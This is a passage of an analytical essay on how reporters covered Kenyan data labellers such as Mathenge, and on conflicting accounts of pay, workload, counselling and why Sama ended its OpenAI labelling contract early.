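Kantrowitz's profile presents Mathenge mostly as a witness to what happened to others, although its headline presents him as a victim. His evidence is most useful as a witness's, because he saw a whole team every day and dealt with managers whom most labellers had little chance to question. A reader who knows him only as a victim misses the value of that evidence, and may also miss that he was skilled at the job and proud of it.

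Treating Mathenge as a witness also has a drawback, because it can obscure what he did himself. Kantrowitz leaves out the complaint to the directors, which is the most important thing Mathenge says he did at Sama. It may not have come up in their interviews. Readers who don't know about the complaint might think that he began to object only after TIME had exposed the project. Knowing about it makes his later union work look like a continuation of something he had tried alone and failed at.

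TIME's emphasis on organising corrects this, but "organiser" covers very different kinds of work. Mathenge calls himself the union's "admin", while others led it, represented it in Nigeria or sued Meta. The label also draws attention to what he did after leaving Sama and away from his time there as a team leader, when his own account suggests he could change very little.

### Whom reporters turned to from 2024 to 2026

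Reporters continued to cover Kenyan data workers, but increasingly focused on people other than Mathenge. The American television programme 60 Minutes centred its 2024 report on Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate and father of two who had labelled images before Sama gave him graphic material to sort. CBS News's *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour* introduces him and his colleagues as people who are "fighting back", which in the broadcast means a lawsuit by nearly 200 workers against Sama and Meta. Nobody mentions Mathenge or the union in the transcript published by Rev.

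The programme includes workers' accounts of several practices that the coverage of ChatGPT had largely ignored. Workers said that Sama hired them for single projects and pushed them to finish early, then stopped paying them when the work was done and thanked them with fried chicken and a soda. Sama denied pushing them to work faster than projects required. Five other workers described Remotasks, a website run by Scale AI, which they said closed accounts just before payday. Scale AI said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a civil rights activist, said that so many people were desperate for work that companies could fill these jobs whatever the pay or conditions.

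In March 2025, Coda Story focused on Mercy, another former Meta worker. She had earned about $180 a month and was living with her family in an unfinished building without electricity. Like the 60 Minutes report, her story shows that the problem extended beyond one OpenAI contract, but it covers her circumstances more than her efforts to change them.

Organisers are more prominent in coverage of the Data Labelers Association. BehanBox, an Indian publication, reports that Joan Kinyua, Michael Geoffrey Asia and Ephantus Kanyugi founded it. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, Kanyugi argues that workers invest heavily before they earn a few cents per task, because many labelling jobs require a degree, a fast internet connection and a good computer. This economic argument is largely missing from the stories about trauma.

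AFP reported in October 2025, in a story carried by CTV News, that the association had 800 members, about twice the last figure the African Content Moderators Union had given. The association was preparing a code of conduct that would guarantee workers a contract with fair pay, breaks, psychological support and freedom to organise. AFP also reported that Kenya had no law regulating data annotation, another name for data labelling. AFP gave the companies more space to reply than many earlier reporters had. OpenAI, for example, said it had strict rules on fair pay and safety for its subcontractors.

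In March 2026 Jason Koebler profiled Asia in 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia had spent eight hours a day labelling pornography, then worked a second job writing messages while posing as AI companions. Koebler describes the damage to Asia's health and marriage, but also introduces him as the association's secretary general and the author of a published account of the work. Koebler quotes a speaker at one of the association's events who compared today's technology companies to the company through which Britain first ruled Kenya. The comparison with empire may have weaknesses, but some workers find it useful for understanding their own position.

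Data workers are also increasingly publishing their own accounts. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua tells the association's story for the same project that published Mathenge's film. Dachwitz, in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026), reported in December on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect groups like Kinyua's around the world. The association also scheduled a webinar with Planetary AI Lab for 23 October 2026, titled *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (ISOC Live, 2026).

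## Where the accounts of the work conflict

TIME, Sama and Mathenge each give a different figure for what the Nairobi labellers earned. TIME reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama told the magazine that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax. Mathenge said he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less, according to TheWrap.

### Pay

The accounts conflict most over the pay of agents, the junior labellers who made up most of the three teams. Perrigo reported that agents took home at least $1.32 an hour, and at most $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. By his figures, even the best-paid agent earned less than the lowest wage Sama said it paid. His upper figure of $2 was for quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels. Sama would not tell him which jobs paid close to $3.74.

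Later articles don't resolve this. *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023) attributes the range of $1.46 to $3.74 to Sama. The Wall Street Journal's figures of about $1.50 to $3.75 look like the same range rounded.

The hourly pay can be checked against the monthly salary. Three employees told Perrigo that agents had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. The explicit-content bonus of about $70 raised this to $240. Mathenge's five nine-hour days a week come to 195 hours in an average month (45 × 52 ÷ 12). Dividing $240 by 195 gives $1.23 an hour before tax, 9 cents less than TIME's lowest figure after tax.

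Perrigo does not show his calculation, but he may have assumed a shorter month. At 20 shifts of nine hours each, an agent would work 180 hours, which gives $1.33 an hour. Agents could also earn commission for speed and accuracy, which the $240 does not include.

Sama may have counted even fewer hours. In a statement about its content moderators, Sama (2022) wrote that it capped their week at 37.4 hours and required an hour and a half of meal and wellness breaks a day. Five nine-hour days without those breaks come to 37.5 hours, so the cap probably excludes the breaks.

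| Hours counted | Hours a month | Salary only | Salary and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 a week | 195 | $0.87 | $1.23 |
| 20 nine-hour shifts a month | 180 | $0.94 | $1.33 |
| 37.4 a week | 162 | $1.05 | $1.48 |

For the shortest week in the table, an agent's hourly pay is within two cents of Sama's lowest figure. This may be a coincidence, since the table doesn't account for tax and Sama did not explain how it calculated hourly pay on the OpenAI project. But TIME and Sama may disagree more about how many hours agents worked than about how much they were paid. Mathenge's figure fits the salary without the bonus. As a team leader he presumably earned more than an agent, so he may have been describing his team's basic pay.

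Payslips for every grade, matched with timesheets for the same months, would settle the question. Perrigo saw some payslips, but he does not state in his article how many he saw or which grades they covered.

### What the $12.50 covered

Sama said the contract rate had to cover labellers, quality analysts, team leaders and overheads. According to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, the rate was per worker. If Sama billed only for labellers' hours, the rate for each hour also had to cover part of a supervisor's wages.

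Perrigo's comparison, in which the rate was six to nine times take-home pay, is therefore a poor guide to Sama's profit. But even by Sama's own figures, a worker took home only 12% to 30% of the rate. Sama has not broken down the rest. Its budget for the project would show how much went on supervision, offices and profit.

It is also unclear what OpenAI knew about the workers' pay. The company told Kantrowitz it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, and told The Wall Street Journal it had not known the workers received only a small fraction of the fee. The second statement is easier to believe, because any company that hires an outsourcing firm expects the firm to keep part of the fee. Correspondence from the contract negotiations would show whether OpenAI ever asked about wages.

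### Whether the pay was fair

Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. The case for this view is that pay should be judged against what else a worker in Nairobi could earn, and that many people there could not find work at all. How scarce jobs were depends on the measure. CBS News gives youth unemployment in Kenya as up to 67%, while Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9%.

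The best evidence for Sama comes from a paper that is otherwise critical of it, *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 46 interviews with workers and managers in Kenya and Uganda. One senior manager estimated that Sama paid 10% to 15% more than other outsourcing companies in the region, and workers who had been at other firms rated it among the better employers. The paper also cites a randomised trial, run from 2017 to 2020, in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not.

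TIME's comparison with the minimum wage is less favourable. Kenya has no universal minimum, but Perrigo found that receptionists in Nairobi had to be paid at least $1.52 an hour at the time. By his figures, every agent took home less than that, and by Sama's own figure, so did its lowest-paid workers. The comparison may overstate the gap, because the labellers' figures are after tax and the legal minimum is probably before tax. The labellers took home more than the statutory minimum given by Appen, a rival labelling company, which puts it at $0.73 an hour in its response to allegations from Kenyan workers.

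Sama's claim to have paid moderators twice the living wage is harder to defend if it includes the OpenAI labellers. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama's own estimate of a living wage in Kenya in 2022 was 27,469 shillings a month. An agent's basic salary was 76% of that, and the bonus for reading explicit, disturbing material raised the total to about 8% above the estimate.

That bonus is central to the argument against Sama. Ordinary local wages, such as a receptionist's, are a poor comparison because those jobs don't involve reading descriptions of abuse all day. Spread over 195 hours, the $70 comes to 36 cents an hour. The labellers who petitioned parliament also told Rowe that Sama had not adequately warned them how disturbing the material would be. If so, they could not weigh the pay against the harm when they took the job.

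Wambalo, the former Sama worker, rejects comparisons with local wages. He told CBS News that technology companies should not pay $2 for work they would value at $30 in the United States.

Muldoon and colleagues partly defend low pay by arguing that clients can move outsourced work to another country over small differences in price. That argument applies less well here, because OpenAI had already agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. Doubling an agent's lowest take-home pay would have used about another tenth of that rate.

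The local-wage argument is a convincing reason for someone to take the job, but a much weaker defence of how Sama divided OpenAI's money, especially when the work could cause lasting harm. Sama audits the living wage every year. Its 2021 audit could not settle what is fair, but it would show whether the company met its own standard when the project began.

### Later research on Sama's working conditions

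Muldoon and colleagues did their fieldwork for Fairwork in April and May 2023, a year after the OpenAI project ended, so their findings bear on that project only indirectly. Most of the workers they spoke to had contracts of one or three months, although managers had said that most employees might be on yearly ones. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for new work. Some said they stayed late or came in on Saturdays, unpaid, to meet their targets. Interviewees also reported sexual harassment by managers.

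Fairwork (2023) published its first rating of Sama that December. Sama's score had risen from 0 to 5 out of 10 after the company made or promised 24 changes. It said it would raise basic pay to the living wage, make one-year contracts the default and end unpaid overtime.

Two years later Fairwork lowered the score to 3. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the changes, and it found that the company's living-wage formula left out the cost of feeding dependants. By August 2025 Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, almost the same in dollars as an agent on the OpenAI project had received, including the bonus.

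Sama arranged most of the study interviews in 2023, which may have favoured the company. In 2025 it refused Fairwork access to its offices, so Fairwork found 32 workers through unions, other organisations and a public appeal, which may have favoured Sama's critics. Workers in both studies complained of unpaid overtime, insecure contracts and fear of speaking up, which makes similar complaints from the OpenAI teams more believable. However, Fairwork also withholds points when it lacks evidence, so a missing point does not always mean it found a problem.

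### Workload and headcount

Three employees told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Okinyi told Rowe he read up to 700 a day. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, which implies that Sama set them.

Without breaks, a worker would have almost eight minutes for each of 70 passages, about two minutes for each of 250, or 46 seconds for each of 700. Perrigo reported that passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Nobody could read 700 of the longest in a day, but someone could read 700 short ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that the first passages were no more than two sentences long and later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. Okinyi may have been describing the early weeks, and Sama may have been describing a target for longer texts. Okinyi was also a quality analyst, so he may have read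 more passages than an agent did.

The size of the project somewhat supports Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift. OpenAI's payments would have covered 12,000 hours, or roughly 1,330 shifts. At Sama's rate, workers would have read about 93,000 passages, which fits TIME's report that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands". At 150 a shift, the total would be about 200,000. But the workers' numbers would also fit if two or three people read each passage, as quality checks might require.

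The workload also affects hourly pay. If an agent had to work five unpaid hours a week to reach a target, as some workers in Fairwork's 2023 study did on other projects, $240 a month would come to $1.11 an hour.

Reports also differ on how many people did the work. Perrigo reported around three dozen, The Wall Street Journal about 50, and Rowe 51. The higher numbers may include supervisors or people who joined later. Sama's payroll for the project would give the exact number, and logs from its labelling software would show how many passages each person read. By 2023 the company was tracking its workers' productive and idle time by computer, so it may hold similar records from the OpenAI project.

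### Counselling

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said counselling sessions were unhelpful and rare, because Sama pressed them to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions "incorrect" and said workers had both kinds, with licensed therapists available at any time. It later told Rowe that medical benefits also covered psychiatrists.

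Much of this conflict is between the support Sama offered and the support workers could use. A therapist who is available all day may be no help to a worker who would miss a target by leaving the desk. Fairwork's 2025 report supports this concern, as it found that wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Sama then changed its policy to count them as working time.

The complaints about the quality of the counselling are harder to assess. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that counsellors asked how his day had been or what his plans were, and Mathenge had similar complaints. Some therapists begin with such questions, so asking them does not prove that the counsellors were unqualified. But Okinyi also told Rowe that the counsellors did not understand the particular strain of the work.

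A Sama spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company's leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact. But Mathenge told Rowe that he had tried to warn the wellness department about his team and found it "very non-committal", and he has said elsewhere that he took his complaint to a director. The accounts could both be true if the warnings never reached senior executives, though a system that was working well should have passed them on.

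OpenAI told Kantrowitz that it expected the labellers to have counselling and the right to refuse tasks, but it has not said whether it checked at the time that they did. Anonymised appointment records would show how often the labellers saw a counsellor and whether Sama turned down requests. The counsellors' licences would show whether they were qualified.

### Why the contract ended early

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. The project appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. A billing document Perrigo reviewed shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Some of the images were labelled C4, OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

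Sama said its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after work had begun. It said its East African staff objected, and that it stopped the pilot at once and gave notice that it would end all its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed the employees who had dealt with OpenAI, for failing to have the request properly vetted. It later set up an Ethics Guild, an internal group that could refuse work.

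OpenAI described the episode as a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images and had told Sama so as soon as it learned that Sama had tried to collect them. In its first statement to Perrigo, OpenAI confirmed that the delivery included C4 images, but in its second it said it could not confirm this because it had not opened the files.

Four Sama employees said managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, TIME's investigation of the company's Facebook work, published on 14 February. Messages Perrigo reviewed show executives dealing with the damage, including a Lufthansa subsidiary's request that Sama remove signs of their relationship from its website. The chief executive sent the message about winding down the OpenAI work three days after the article.

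Sama has also given other reasons for the decision. In July 2023 it told The Wall Street Journal that it had cancelled because of a dispute over a related project, which is probably the image pilot. A month later it told Rowe that it wanted to focus on its "core competency" in labelling images. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because Sama kept moderating content for Facebook for another year.

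The Facebook contract also complicates the employees' account, because if Sama dropped the OpenAI work over bad publicity about moderation, it might have been expected to drop Facebook first. But the Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million and OpenAI's was worth $200,000, so the OpenAI work was much cheaper to give up.

The image dispute is the better-documented cause, since the billing record and OpenAI's statements confirm that something went wrong with the pilot. The bad publicity may also have made Sama quicker to abandon the text labelling. The date of the East African staff's first complaint would help to separate the two causes. If Sama decided to leave before 14 February, the article cannot have prompted the decision. OpenAI's "additional instructions" would show whether OpenAI asked for illegal images or Sama misunderstood the request.
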